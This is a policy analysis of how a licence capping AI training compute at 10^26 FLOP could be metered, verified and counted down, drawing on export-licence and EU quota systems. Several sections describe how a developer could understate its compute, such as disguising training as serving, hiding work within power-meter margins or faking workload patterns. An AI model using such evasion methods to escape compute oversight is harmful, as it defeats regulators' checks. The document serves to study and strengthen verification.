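The European Commission assumed 50% utilization in its examples. It calculated that a small language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours had used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the 35% implied by Llama's simple count, the same hours would give 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* suggested 30% for large language models. It also cited 56.5% for LaMDA, an earlier Google model, so no single default would have been right for both LaMDA and Llama.

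Idle chips add to the error if the provider uses a theoretical estimate. Suppose the developer keeps its 20,000 chips at provider A but leaves them idle for five days while it fixes a software fault. If provider A assumes 40% utilization, it would still count 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.4% of the cap, that the chips never performed. Counter readings would prevent this error, and power readings would at least show that something was wrong.

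Llama's training suffered a chip failure roughly every three hours, but Erben and colleagues say these failures reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1%. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a failure occurs about every 30 minutes, and keeping a separate log for each chip would become unwieldy. Erben and colleagues would instead let developers submit the average number of chips taking part, their average utilisation and the total running time.

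### Choosing the wrong peak rate

A chip has several peak rates because it can work with numbers of different lengths. The A100, the H100's predecessor, can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit floating-point numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in an 8-bit one.

The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its number format. Under that rule, a developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training at the same utilisation would use up its cap twice as fast. The three providers in the example would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 24 days. If they didn't know about the switch and continued to convert usage at the 16-bit rate, the registry would record 10^26 FLOP on day 49, by which time the chips would have performed 2 × 10^26.

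The provider may not be able to tell which format the developer is using. When different jobs share a chip, it also can't measure each job's utilisation separately. For such cases, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the shortest format in use, which has the highest peak rate, and accept that this may overstate the total. An overestimate does little harm when a regulator is deciding which models to examine, but under a cap it could take away up to half of what the developer was entitled to use. The licence would also have to mention integer operations, because a strict reading of "FLOP" covers only floating-point operations.

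Data sheets often also list a second, higher rate for *sparse* calculations, in which the chip skips half of the numbers in each small group because they are zero. Epoch AI considers this rate relevant only to running finished models. Using it for ordinary training doubles the result. This mistake is easy to make with the H100, because its sparse 16-bit rate is the same as its ordinary 8-bit rate, 1,979 trillion operations per second.

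Even the definition of one operation varies. Chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction. Data sheets count this as two operations, but Epoch AI warns that some *profilers*, software tools that tally a model's operations, count it as one, which halves the total. Epoch AI also found that profilers sometimes omit whole types of operation.

Published figures are therefore worth recalculating. Heim and colleagues wrote that a developer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. At 34% of their ordinary 16-bit peak, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, passing 10^26 after 57 days.

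### Repeated work and mixed chips

Developers can save memory by repeating some or all of the forward pass. If they repeat the whole pass, each token takes eight operations per parameter instead of six. A developer could then truthfully declare 10^25 model operations when its chips had executed 1.33 × 10^25. If failures also forced it to redo an eighth of the run, the chips would have executed 1.5 × 10^25.

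This matters even when the licence clearly specifies which total to count, because the providers may measure different things. If provider A reads its chip counters while provider B relies on the developer's model FLOP utilisation, only A will count the repeated work against the cap. Their totals for identical training could then differ by a third.

Mixing chip types in one account causes a smaller error. The European Commission's formula averages the chips' peak rates, weighted by the number of each type, which works if all the chips have the same utilisation. Suppose half the hours are on H100s at 35% and half on A100s at 50%. Multiplying the average peak by the average utilisation gives a total about 10% too high. The provider can avoid this by calculating each type's computation separately and adding the results, which is easy if the log records the type of every chip. Treating the A100s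 as H100s would cause a much larger error, overstating their computation more than threefold.

### Which unit should the licence use?

So far the cap has been in FLOP, but the authority could also set it in accelerator-hours, or in accelerator-hours weighted by each chip's performance. The table compares the three, assuming 16-bit training at 40% utilisation unless otherwise noted, and uses the chips' peak rates as weights.

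| | FLOP | Accelerator-hours | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for one H100-hour | 1.4 × 10^18 | 1 | 1 |
| Charge for one A100-hour | 4.5 × 10^17 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Size of the cap | 10^26 | 70 million | 70 million |
| FLOP available using only A100s | 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| FLOP available using H100s at 50% | 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^26 |
| Idle chips | No charge if measured | Full charge | Full charge |

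Accelerator-hours are the easiest to count, since the provider already bills for them and nobody has to estimate utilisation. They work well for some other kinds of checking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips were doing, and inspectors confirm as much of it as they can. The data centre then tries to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

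A cap set in raw hours, though, would favour whoever had the newest chips. With a chip twice as fast as the H100, a licence for 70 million hours would allow 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The authority would have to lower the cap with every new generation of chips, or specify which ones the developer could use.

Weighted hours deal with that problem, and physicists have used them for years. The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid links computing centres in more than 40 countries that process data from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The centres own many generations of processor, so one machine may do much more computation in an hour than another. Each centre runs a standard benchmark on its machines and multiplies each job's hours by the score of the machine it ran on. A central accounting system collects the results, and the Grid's managers compare them with the amount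 of computing each centre promised to supply.

The Grid has had to change its benchmark as its work changed. For many years it used HEP-SPEC06, which came from a commercial set of test programs. In 2023 it adopted HEPScore23, which runs software from the physics experiments. The designers scaled the new score to match the old one on a reference machine, so existing promises and totals still made sense. An authority that changed its weights while licences were in force would need to do something similar.

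A computation licence could copy this method by timing each type of chip on a standard training job. NVIDIA's instructions for Llama 3.1 405B already include a way to time training and convert the result into tokens per second. Providers could then base their weights on tests like that instead of the peak rates in data sheets. But a chip that does well on Llama might do less well on a model with a different design, and somebody would have to decide which number format to test. The Grid has not solved this for AI chips, because HEPScore23 tests ordinary processors, not GPUs. The Grid's accounting is also easier, because nobody has to stop a calculation when a centre reaches the amount it promised.

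The US export rules use a different weighting, called "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either 16-bit or 8-bit format, because it processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast. If a licence weighted operations in this way, the provider would not need to know the format. However, Erben and colleagues say that the format makes only a marginal difference to the capability of models trained with the same number of FLOP. If they are right, counting an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one would let a developer train a more capable model under the same cap.

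FLOP are probably still the best unit for the cap. Existing thresholds use them, and they come closer than hours to measuring the training that the authority wants to limit. Providers could keep recording accelerator-hours by chip type, and the authority could publish a fixed conversion rate for each chip type and number format. At 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per H100-hour, Llama's training would have counted as 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 8% more than the detailed count. A developer that thought the rate was too high could ask for a correction based on measured utilisation.

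Developers that ran their chips more efficiently than the assumed rate would have no reason to ask for a correction, and some of their computation would not count against the cap. If the assumed rate were 40%, a developer running at 50% utilisation would have performed 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP when only 10^26 was counted. The authority could set the rate near the top of the usual range, at perhaps 60%, and let developers prove that their utilisation was lower. The developer would then want to produce Provider A's counter readings as evidence, although every reduction in the count would still depend on the provider measuring utilisation correctly.

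## How far can the measurement be trusted when someone wants it to be low?

The errors described so far were unintentional, but a developer close to its cap gains from a low recorded drawdown. Its ability to understate its use depends on who keeps the records. A developer that is a customer of provider A has to hide its work from a company that controls the building, the chips and the bill, whereas a developer that owns provider A employs the people who send the usage reports.

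### A customer and an honest provider

Billed hours are hard for a customer to falsify because provider A's own systems assign the chips and time their use. The customer cannot edit those records or run anything on a chip that provider A has not assigned to it. In the example, provider A has billed the developer for 23.4 million accelerator-hours by the time the cap runs out on day 49, and the developer cannot reduce that number through anything it does on the chips.

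The developer has more influence over the conversion from hours to FLOP, because it can run the chips more efficiently than provider A assumes. An honest provider can correct the estimate by measuring utilisation itself.

Billed hours also do not show what the work was for. If the licence exempts serving customers, a developer can keep 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP from counting towards the cap by falsely reporting a quarter of its training hours at provider A as serving. To catch this, provider A would have to recognise training without seeing the code.

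### Telling training from other work

Machine-learning classifiers can identify AI training well when nobody is trying to fool them. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The classifiers were trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains records from a research computing cluster, and used readings of power, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the processing cores were.

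That result may not hold under a licence. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion, and that they become less accurate when a developer spreads its training across providers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites later work in which classifiers lost accuracy on disguised workloads. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a well-funded developer could often make training look like ordinary use by accepting a slowdown of perhaps 20%.

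Even without evasion, a classifier that is 95% accurate can flag mostly the wrong jobs when training is rare. Suppose provider A runs 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are training, and the classifier is right about 95% of each kind. It will find nine or ten of the training jobs, but it will also flag about 50 of the others. An inspector could look into 60 jobs, but a registry could not automatically count all of them against somebody's cap.

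Scher and Thiergart describe a way to make classification harder to fool. An inspector could read a chatbot's code while recording the power draw and network traffic of the chips running it. The inspector would then monitor only those readings, and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. The developer may not want to let the inspector see its code, even temporarily.

The other way is to make large-scale training impractical on some of the chips. Thousands of chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, while running a text chatbot requires much less communication between chips. Provider A could divide the chatbot's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this could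 be ready within a year, but better methods of training over slow connections could defeat it, and the limits might be too strict for a service that handles video.

### When the provider is also the developer

An independent provider also has some reason to under-report, since a customer that reaches its cap stops buying. But the provider still wants to be paid for every hour. If it bills the developer for 23.4 million hours and reports 15 million to the registry, an auditor can find the difference by comparing the report with the invoice or the developer's own accounts, unless both companies keep false records that match.

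A company that trains models on its own chips may never issue an invoice. The same managers can control the allocation logs, the internal charges and the reports to the registry, and they also control the chips' software. Kimpson and colleagues point out that readings of utilisation and memory traffic come from hardware the operator controls, and that the tamper-resistant versions needed to rely on them do not yet exist. Measured utilisation is therefore weak evidence against a dishonest provider, even though it is the best evidence against a dishonest customer.

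The authority would need evidence that the company does not produce itself, such as chip purchase records, inspections and electricity meters under outside control. It could also use whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* because they need no new technology and large AI projects employ hundreds of people. The paper notes that whistleblowers contributed to about $2 billion in fines by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023. These methods work better when more people know about the violation, and a false usage report might need only a handful of accomplices, far fewer than a secret data centre.

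### Closing a site's books

Inspectors who distrust the reports can work out how much computing the site's chips could have done and subtract the work that the operator has declared and proved. The remainder is unexplained and might be hidden training. Baker and colleagues assume throughout that the operator might cheat, so their version of this method suits a provider that is also the developer.

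The operator first has to prove that the declared work took place. For a training run, it would keep copies of the model saved at intervals, along with the data, settings and random numbers used. Inspectors would re-run short segments in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. Doing so gives the inspectors access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets, at least inside that data centre. Chips also introduce small random differences, so an honest re-run may not match exactly. An operator might exaggerate its declared work to conceal undeclared work, and Baker and colleagues consider some forms of this difficult to detect.

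They then offer three ways to compare the proven work with the site's total. Suppose inspectors use them at provider A on day 49, after re-running enough of the training to accept the declared 3.3 × 10^25 model operations. Suppose also that the chips repeated every forward pass to save memory, so they executed 4.4 × 10^25 operations in all.

| Method | Site total | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
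| Assume the declared work ran efficiently, at 50% utilisation | 23.4 million chip-hours | 18.7 million | 4.7 million |
| Estimate hardware operations from power readings | 4.4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Match each hour's physical readings to the declared work | 23.4 million chip-hours | Hours that match | Hours that do not |

Provider A is honest in this example, yet the first two methods leave a large amount unexplained. The unexplained 4.7 million hours arise because its training ran at 40% utilisation, below the 50% that the inspectors assumed. At 50%, those hours would be enough for another 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the inspectors assumed 40% instead, the hours would be accounted for, but an operator that secretly reached 50% could finish the declared work early and use the same 4.7 million hours for something else. Inspectors cannot distinguish these cases from hours alone,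 because utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software.

The gap in the second row is the repeated work, and Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could hide training in such a gap. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much work the operator may repeat. Banning repeated work would close the gap but make training considerably less efficient.

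With the third method, inspectors don't have to guess the utilisation. They record the power and network patterns of the declared work on similar chips, then look for the same patterns at the site. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fake these patterns. They suggest using the method alongside the first, since a change that made training unexpectedly efficient would probably alter the pattern too.

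To reduce false alarms, the inspectors could base the assumed utilisation on the best that similar projects have achieved, and help the operator reach it. Some unexplained work would remain. Under a treaty that bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a site with 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained would pass, because that is far too little for a banned run. But the same amount is 8.3% of a licensed cap of 10^26 FLOP, and similar gaps at all three sites would total 25%.

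### What a power meter can rule out

Electricity consumption is useful evidence because chips cannot compute without power, and software running on the chips cannot tamper with a meter outside them. But converting energy into FLOP is difficult.

In a small experiment, a researcher ran 88 imitation training jobs on two Nvidia V100s, an older type of chip. The researcher fitted an estimator to two thirds of the jobs, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 200 times with different splits. The best version, a small neural network that used readings of power, memory activity and traffic between the chips, had a median error of 10.4%. A simple formula based on power alone came close, at 12.9%. When the researcher tried to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. The same person designed the estimator and the attacks, and the power readings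 came from the chips' own sensors, so the experiment doesn't show how well an outside meter would work against an independent opponent.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much work an operator could hide from a perfect meter. They express this as a fraction of the work the chip could have done over the same period at its peak rate in the declared number format. A result of 0.5 would mean that an operator could hide half that much work. The result can exceed 1 because the hidden work could use a format in which the chip runs faster.

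The answer for Nvidia's A100 was 1.16, even assuming that the declared work really ran and that somebody checked its number format. It is that high because the energy needed for one operation varies. The energy ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) across all the formats and data tested, and it still varied by a factor of two with 16-bit numbers only. The inspector has to allow for the declared work having used a lot of energy per operation, and if it actually used little, the difference could have powered something else.

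The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. A fully occupied chip has no free time for it, and a nearly idle chip has little declared energy use to hide it behind. The worst case is when the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity, close to the 40% in the example.

The 1.16 is an upper limit that assumes several things favor the cheat at once. In a test on real chips, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity, so the true maximum lies between those two figures. They then calculated how much additional checks and assumptions would lower the limit.

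| What the inspector adds | Hidden work still possible, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Power meter, with the number format checked | 1.16 |
| Declared work re-run, with the chip's clock speed known | 0.34 |
| Hidden work assumed to need as much energy as a real AI model | 0.071 |
| Chip assumed to have been warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work shows how much energy it should have needed. This helps only if the inspector also knows the clock speed the operator used, because a chip's voltage, and so its energy use, changes with its speed. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing the clock is ready for use, though an antenna beside the rack might work. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the inspector's chips need nearly the same energy per operation as the operator's. With a larger mismatch,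 as there might be between chips from different makers, the figure would be about 0.54.

The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on an assumption about what the cheater is computing. The higher figures allow for hidden operations that use 0.51 picojoules each, which the researchers measured by multiplying zeros. Multiplying zeros doesn't train a model, so they also measured part of a real language model processing text, which used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. They tested only two versions of it and do not claim that all useful work uses as much energy. The last step leaves out the low power draw of a cold chip, because a chip that works through the whole period is never cold.

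The 0.059 figure therefore depends on a check that nobody can yet perform and on assumptions that a cheat might get around. All the measurements came from A100s in one cluster, tested one at a time, with energy readings from the chips themselves. A meter on the power supply would also pick up cooling and other losses, which would raise the limits. Kimpson and colleagues give no figure for a whole data centre.

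### Signed receipts from the chips

If the chips could report their own work in a form the operator could not alter, the authority would not have to infer it from energy use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, through which all the chip's data would pass. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret key that the second processor uses to sign its reports.

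Whenever the chip produced an intermediate result, the second processor would attach a signed receipt for the computation behind it. The next chip to use that result would add its own work to the receipt and pass it on. At the end of training, the receipts would lead back to the random numbers the model started with, and their sum would be the total computation used. The processors could reveal only that this total was below a limit, which would keep the details of the training private.

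The chain of receipts for a finished model would leave out abandoned runs, because they contribute nothing to its final parameters. If the licence counts those runs, each chip would also have to report a running total of all the computation it did.

The main missing part is an enclosure that can withstand a government's attempts to open it. The designers also need to prevent double-counting when many chips use the same result, and to stop developers from bringing in uncounted computation disguised as training data. Petrie and colleagues think both problems can probably be solved. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much the second processor would slow the chip down.

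In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test a version for existing chips in less than two years. In the meantime, Ansari suggests that the performance counters already in H100s could serve for domestic rules as long as providers cooperate, but these counters were meant for debugging, and firmware can access them.

Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions would still need occasional physical inspections. A chip outside the scheme would issue no receipts, so the authority would also need a reliable count of the chips at each site.

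### How much of the cap to hold back

The authority could allow for hidden work by stopping the developer before the reported total reaches 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how early it would have to stop the developer if the same checks applied at all three providers.

At 40% utilisation, the chips' full capacity is 2.5 times the reported work, so hidden work equal to 5.9% of capacity adds about 0.15 FLOP for every FLOP reported. The figures based on Kimpson and colleagues' limits are only rough illustrations, because they apply A100 results to thousands of H100s. The 5% error in the first row is an assumption.

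| What the authority relies on | Possible uncharged FLOP per FLOP reported | Stop when the reported total reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Honest providers that measure utilisation to within 5% | 0.05 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Honest providers that assume 40% when it could be 60% | 0.5 | 6.7 × 10^25 |
| A count of the chips, and no trust in the provider | 4.0 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Power meters, with the number format checked | 2.9 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
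| The same, with declared work re-run and clock speeds known | 0.85 | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| All of Kimpson and colleagues' checks and assumptions | 0.15 | 8.7 × 10^25 |
| Closed books, if nobody can exceed 50% utilisation | 0.25 | 8.0 × 10^25 |

Power meters alone add little to a count of the chips. With only a chip count, the authority has to assume every chip always ran at its 8-bit peak, which would stop the example on day 10. Meters would extend that only to day 13. The result for closed books looks much better, but it depends on the 50% ceiling. A developer that found a way to train at 60% would have more hours to spare than the inspectors thought.

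Receipts are missing from the table because nobody has measured their error. If they worked as intended, the margin would mainly have to cover faults and chips outside the scheme.

The registry could set a separate margin for each provider, because a single margin for the whole licence would penalise the developer at well-checked providers for weak checks elsewhere. Suppose the developer owns provider A, while B and C are independent and measure utilisation. Each FLOP reported by B or C would count as 1.05 against the cap. If the authority could do no more at provider A than count its chips, each FLOP reported there would count as 5, and the run would have to stop on day 21. If provider A met all of Kimpson and colleagues' conditions, each FLOP would count as 1.15 and the run could continue until about day 45, which would give the developer a strong reason to let the inspectors in.

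## How do export licences and customs quotas count down?

Once a provider reports a usable figure, somebody has to subtract it from the cap. Customs authorities already do this with goods. A company licensed to export 100 machines may send them in a dozen shipments over several years, and the customs computer deducts each one from the licence. The European Union runs a larger system for import quotas, in which customs offices in 27 countries draw on the same balance.

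### US arms licences

The State Department licenses exports of US weapons and military equipment, and it used to issue those licences on paper. Under its *Filing of export licenses and Shipper's Export Declarations* (1997), an exporter had to leave the licence with customs at the port before shipping anything. This presumably made it hard to use one licence at two ports at once. If the licence expired before all the goods had shipped, the exporter had to apply for a new one to cover the rest.

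Exporters now describe each shipment in the Automated Export System, which US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) operates. The rule reproduced in LegalFix's *Filing, retention, and return of export licenses and filing of export information* requires them to file before any hardware leaves the country. When the system accepts a filing, it issues a transaction number as proof and deducts the shipment from the licence, so the deduction comes before the export.

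The Census Bureau's *Understanding Basic Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) License Requirements* (2011) told exporters that each accepted shipment reduces the licence's balance by the value of the shipment. The Export Law Blog objected that the remaining quantity falls too. If an exporter has a licence for five $10 items and ships two, it has three items and $30 left.

If an exporter files for more than the value remaining on a licence, the filing fails. The Census Bureau's *Tips on How to Resolve AES Fatal Errors* explains that the system then leaves the licence unchanged, and the exporter must correct the value and file again. When a licence runs out, the exporter gets only an informational message, and the Census Bureau worried that busy exporters would overlook it.

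When the arms-licensing office, the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), approved corrections to mistyped prices or quantities, the corrections never reached the customs system, which kept counting from the wrong total, according to DDTC's *DSP Amendments for Value or Quantity Changes* (2009). DDTC stopped making such corrections and told exporters to apply for a replacement licence. Two years later, the Census Bureau was still telling exporters to request an amendment if they needed more value. A computation licence could have the same problem if the authority kept the cap in one database and the registry kept the balance in another.

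Moving licences from paper to computers also meant setting an opening balance. Temporary licences, which cover goods that will later return, moved to the customs systems in January 2017. Learn Export Compliance's *Department of State Import and Export Electronic Filings* describes how holders of older licences had to write to customs with the total value of their earlier import shipments, so the new electronic balance began with a figure from the licence holder. A registry would need a similar declaration from any developer whose training run was already under way.

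### US licences for dual-use goods

*Dual-use* goods, such as advanced chips, have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security licenses their export. Under the Bureau's *Part 750*, a licence for goods limits both their quantity and their total dollar value. The exporting company normally holds the licence and is responsible for its use. It must keep shipping records and cannot transfer the licence to another company without approval. A licence generally lasts four years, though the Bureau may extend it if, for example, the goods take too long to manufacture.

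The exporter may exceed the licence's value by up to 10%, but not its quantity. The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, still contained this rule in June 2026 under *Shipping tolerances*. Suppose a company has a licence for 100 servers at $300,000 each, or $30 million in total. It ships 60 of them for $18 million, and then the price rises.

| Price of each remaining server | Servers it may still ship | Total value shipped |
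|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 40 | $30.0 million |
| $345,000 | 40 | $31.8 million |
| $400,000 | 37 | $32.8 million |

At $400,000 each, a 38th server would take the total past $33 million, so the company would need a replacement licence for the last three servers. If the price had fallen instead, it could not have spent the savings on a 101st server.

Arms licences have a similar tolerance. According to the eCFR's *Monetary value of shipments*, the extra 10% must not bring a contract for major defence equipment to $14 million, or one for other defence articles and services to $50 million. The government generally has to notify Congress of sales at those levels, so an exporter cannot use the tolerance to cross another legal threshold.

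For a decade, exporters could keep filing against a dual-use licence whatever its balance. Mohawk Global, a logistics company, reported in 2016 that the export system had begun to warn companies when a licence was used up, when they had exceeded the 10% tolerance, or when the balance might be negative. CBP's *Update to AESTIR Appendix A* announced that from 25 September 2026 customs would reject any filing that took the total above 110% of the licensed value. This check concerns value, so it would not by itself catch an exporter that shipped too many items at a low price.

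Accelerator-hours and FLOP are like the quantity and value of a shipment. Provider A knows exactly how many accelerator-hours it supplied, but the number of FLOP depends on an estimate of utilisation, much as value depends on a price that can change. A licence could therefore limit both, with no tolerance on the hours and a small one on the FLOP. A tolerance of ten per cent would be too generous, because on a cap of 10^26 FLOP it would allow an extra 10^25, the European threshold for an entire model.

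### UK licences

In the United Kingdom, the Export Control Joint Unit issues export licences, and HM Revenue & Customs tracks their use. The exporter puts the licence number and the quantity on its customs declaration, and the declaration system deducts that quantity from the licence. A standard individual licence names the goods, the recipient and the amount, and usually lasts two years.

British exporters can also use open general licences for many less sensitive exports. These licences have no quantity limit, so there is no balance to count down. The exporter registers, keeps records of what it sends, and lets government inspectors check those records. An authority unsure whether it could run a live registry might choose a similar system for smaller AI developers.

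### EU tariff quotas

A *tariff quota* lets a set amount of a product into the European Union at a reduced rate of duty. Importers pay the full rate on anything beyond that amount. Many of these quotas are first-come, first-served across the whole Union. An importer requests a share of the quota in its customs declaration, and the national customs office checks the request and sends it to the European Commission, which deducts the amount from a central balance.

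On each working day, the Commission considers requests from declarations that customs offices accepted at least two working days earlier. It serves them by date of acceptance. If the requests for one date exceed the balance, it gives every importer the same percentage of the amount requested. The time of day makes no difference, so a fast customs office has no advantage over a slow one that accepted a declaration on the same date, provided the slow one sends its request in time.

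Suppose that on a Wednesday morning a quota for tinned fish has 1,000 tonnes left. The Commission has received these requests:

| Customs office | Declaration accepted | Tonnes requested | Tonnes allocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | Friday | 400 | 400 |
| Rotterdam | Monday | 500 | 300 |
| Antwerp | Monday | 300 | 180 |
| Gdańsk | Monday | 200 | 120 |
| Marseille | Tuesday | 100 | 0 |

Hamburg's customs office sent its request late, but Friday is the earliest date, so its importer gets everything it asked for. That leaves 600 tonnes for Monday's three requests, which total 1,000, so each importer receives 60% of what it requested. The Commission will not consider Marseille's request until Thursday, when nothing will be left. If Hamburg had waited until Thursday to send its request, its importer would have got nothing either.

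The Rotterdam importer pays full duty on its other 200 tonnes. Customs offices ask for a financial guarantee to make sure that importers can pay once a quota becomes *critical*, normally when 90% of it has been used. An office that discovers it claimed too much returns the excess to the central balance, and the Commission can give that amount to somebody else.

This method would divide the last part of a computation cap fairly. If 3 × 10^24 FLOP remained and each of three providers claimed 2 × 10^24 for the same day, each would get 10^24. But the chips would already have performed all 6 × 10^24, exceeding the cap by 3 × 10^24. The Commission can wait two days before dividing a quota because an importer that misses out pays more duty. In the example, the three providers would perform about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP during a two-day wait, or 4% of the cap. A developer cannot undo that computation by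 paying a higher rate, so the providers would have to claim their shares before running the work.

Importers also cannot gain much by inflating their requests, since each one has to match goods on a customs declaration. A provider asking for computation in advance would have no goods to show, so it could ask for twice what it needed in case the registry cut every request by half.

### Certificates and fluorinated gases

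Some goods entering the European Union also need a certificate, for example to show that food is organic or has passed a health check. An importer may split a certified consignment and declare the parts in different countries, so customs offices that check only their own records could together let in more than the certificate covers. Under a 2022 law, the Union is linking national customs systems to its central certificate databases so that customs offices can report what they release and the central database can deduct it from the certified quantity.

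The Union uses the same connection for fluorinated gases. The most important group, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), cools refrigerators and air conditioners but also warms the climate. The Commission gives each importer or producer a yearly quota in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. One tonne of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, counts as 1,430 tonnes, and one tonne of HFC-32 counts as 675. A company with a quota of 14,300 tonnes could import 10 tonnes of the first gas or about 21 tonnes of the second.

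That resembles the weighted hours that a computation licence might use for different chips. The regulation lists a weighting for each gas, so a customs office needs to know only which gas is in the cylinder and its mass, not how much warming it will actually cause.

If a company exceeded its quota under the Union's 2014 regulation on these gases, the Commission took twice the excess off its next allocation. This penalty works for a company that needs a new quota every year, but a developer that has finished its model may not need another licence for some time. By then, the penalty could be small compared with what the developer gained from the extra training.

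### The systems side by side

| | US arms licence | US dual-use licence | UK individual licence | EU tariff quota | EU gas quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Items and dollars | Items and dollars | Quantity of goods | Often tonnes | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent |
| Who reports use | Exporter or its agent | Exporter or its agent | Exporter or its agent | National customs, from the importer's declaration | Importer, with data from customs |
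| Who keeps the balance | Customs | Customs, using licence data from BIS | Customs | European Commission | European Commission |
| When the balance changes | When customs accepts the filing, before export | When customs accepts the filing | When customs processes the declaration | At least two working days after customs accepts the declaration | When customs releases the gas, with a yearly report to settle the total |
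| Simultaneous claims | One exporter's filings share the balance | One exporter's filings share the balance | One exporter's declarations share the balance | Earliest date first, then equal percentages | Each company has its own quota |
| Tolerance | 10% on value, none on quantity | 10% on value, none on quantity | None above the licensed quantity | None | None |
| Errors | Exporter refiles, but a wrong licence total needs a new licence | Exporter corrects the filing | Exporter corrects the declaration | Customs returns the excess to the balance | Company corrects its report |
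| Unused quantity | Lapses when the licence expires | Lapses unless BIS extends the licence | Lapses when the licence expires | Normally lapses when the quota period ends | Lapses at the end of the year |

In the first three columns, one exporter holds the licence and makes or authorises every filing, so it can avoid exceeding the limit by keeping accurate records of its own. The tariff quota is the only one where unrelated parties compete for the same balance every day. Three rival cloud companies serving one developer would be closer to the tariff quota.

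### Quantity limits on AI chips

The United States has twice written quantity limits for AI chips. The first was in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. It would have given most countries that were neither close US allies nor under a US arms embargo an allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance each for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

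Small orders fell under a separate exception and did not count against the allocation. Each recipient could get up to 26.9 million units a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s. Thirty recipients at that limit could have brought more chips into a country in one year than its whole three-year allocation.

Nobody had to comply with these limits, because the next administration announced in May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule nevertheless remained legally in effect, and that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The Bureau formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight list the exception for small orders among the parts removed.

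The second limit applies to China. Visual Compliance's *BIS Revises Semiconductor Export Licensing Rule for China* describes a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, under which the Bureau considers applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. One condition is that the total processing performance of a chip model shipped to China may not exceed half of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. Chips for China still need a licence after the November rule, which Morrison Foerster says restored the earlier licence requirements for countries under a US arms embargo.

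This limit rises with domestic sales. If Nvidia had sold 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 200,000 to China, and every two further sales at home would allow one more. Customs officers would need the seller's domestic sales figures as well as export filings to work out the balance, because the filings don't cover chips sold within the United States. An authority that licensed computation would similarly depend on cloud providers' records.

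Both rules count chips, which can keep working for years after they are deducted. At 40% utilisation, one country's allocation of 50,000 H100s would perform the example's cap of 10^26 FLOP every 59 days, or nearly 19 times over three years.

### Where computation differs from goods

An exporter files once for each shipment, and customs deducts it from the quota once. Training runs continuously, so any division into separate deductions is arbitrary, but the registry could treat each day's computation, or each block it approves in advance, as a shipment. Even with three providers reporting daily, it would handle far fewer filings than a customs service does.

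The port officer's role is harder to reproduce for computing power. Customs relies mostly on what exporters declare, and the export system checks the declared value against the remaining balance without a physical inspection, but a suspicious officer can stop a shipment and count the items. When provider A reports a day's computation, the work is over and there are no goods to count, so an inspector has to rely on counters, power readings or rerunning part of the training.

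Inspections of physical goods can also fail. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men of smuggling servers to China. The scheme allegedly involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with the right labels and serial-number stickers. Export records would not have exposed this, because they show how many items a company has shipped over time, not how many are still at the site. The balance on a computation licence would at least measure the activity the authority wants to limit.

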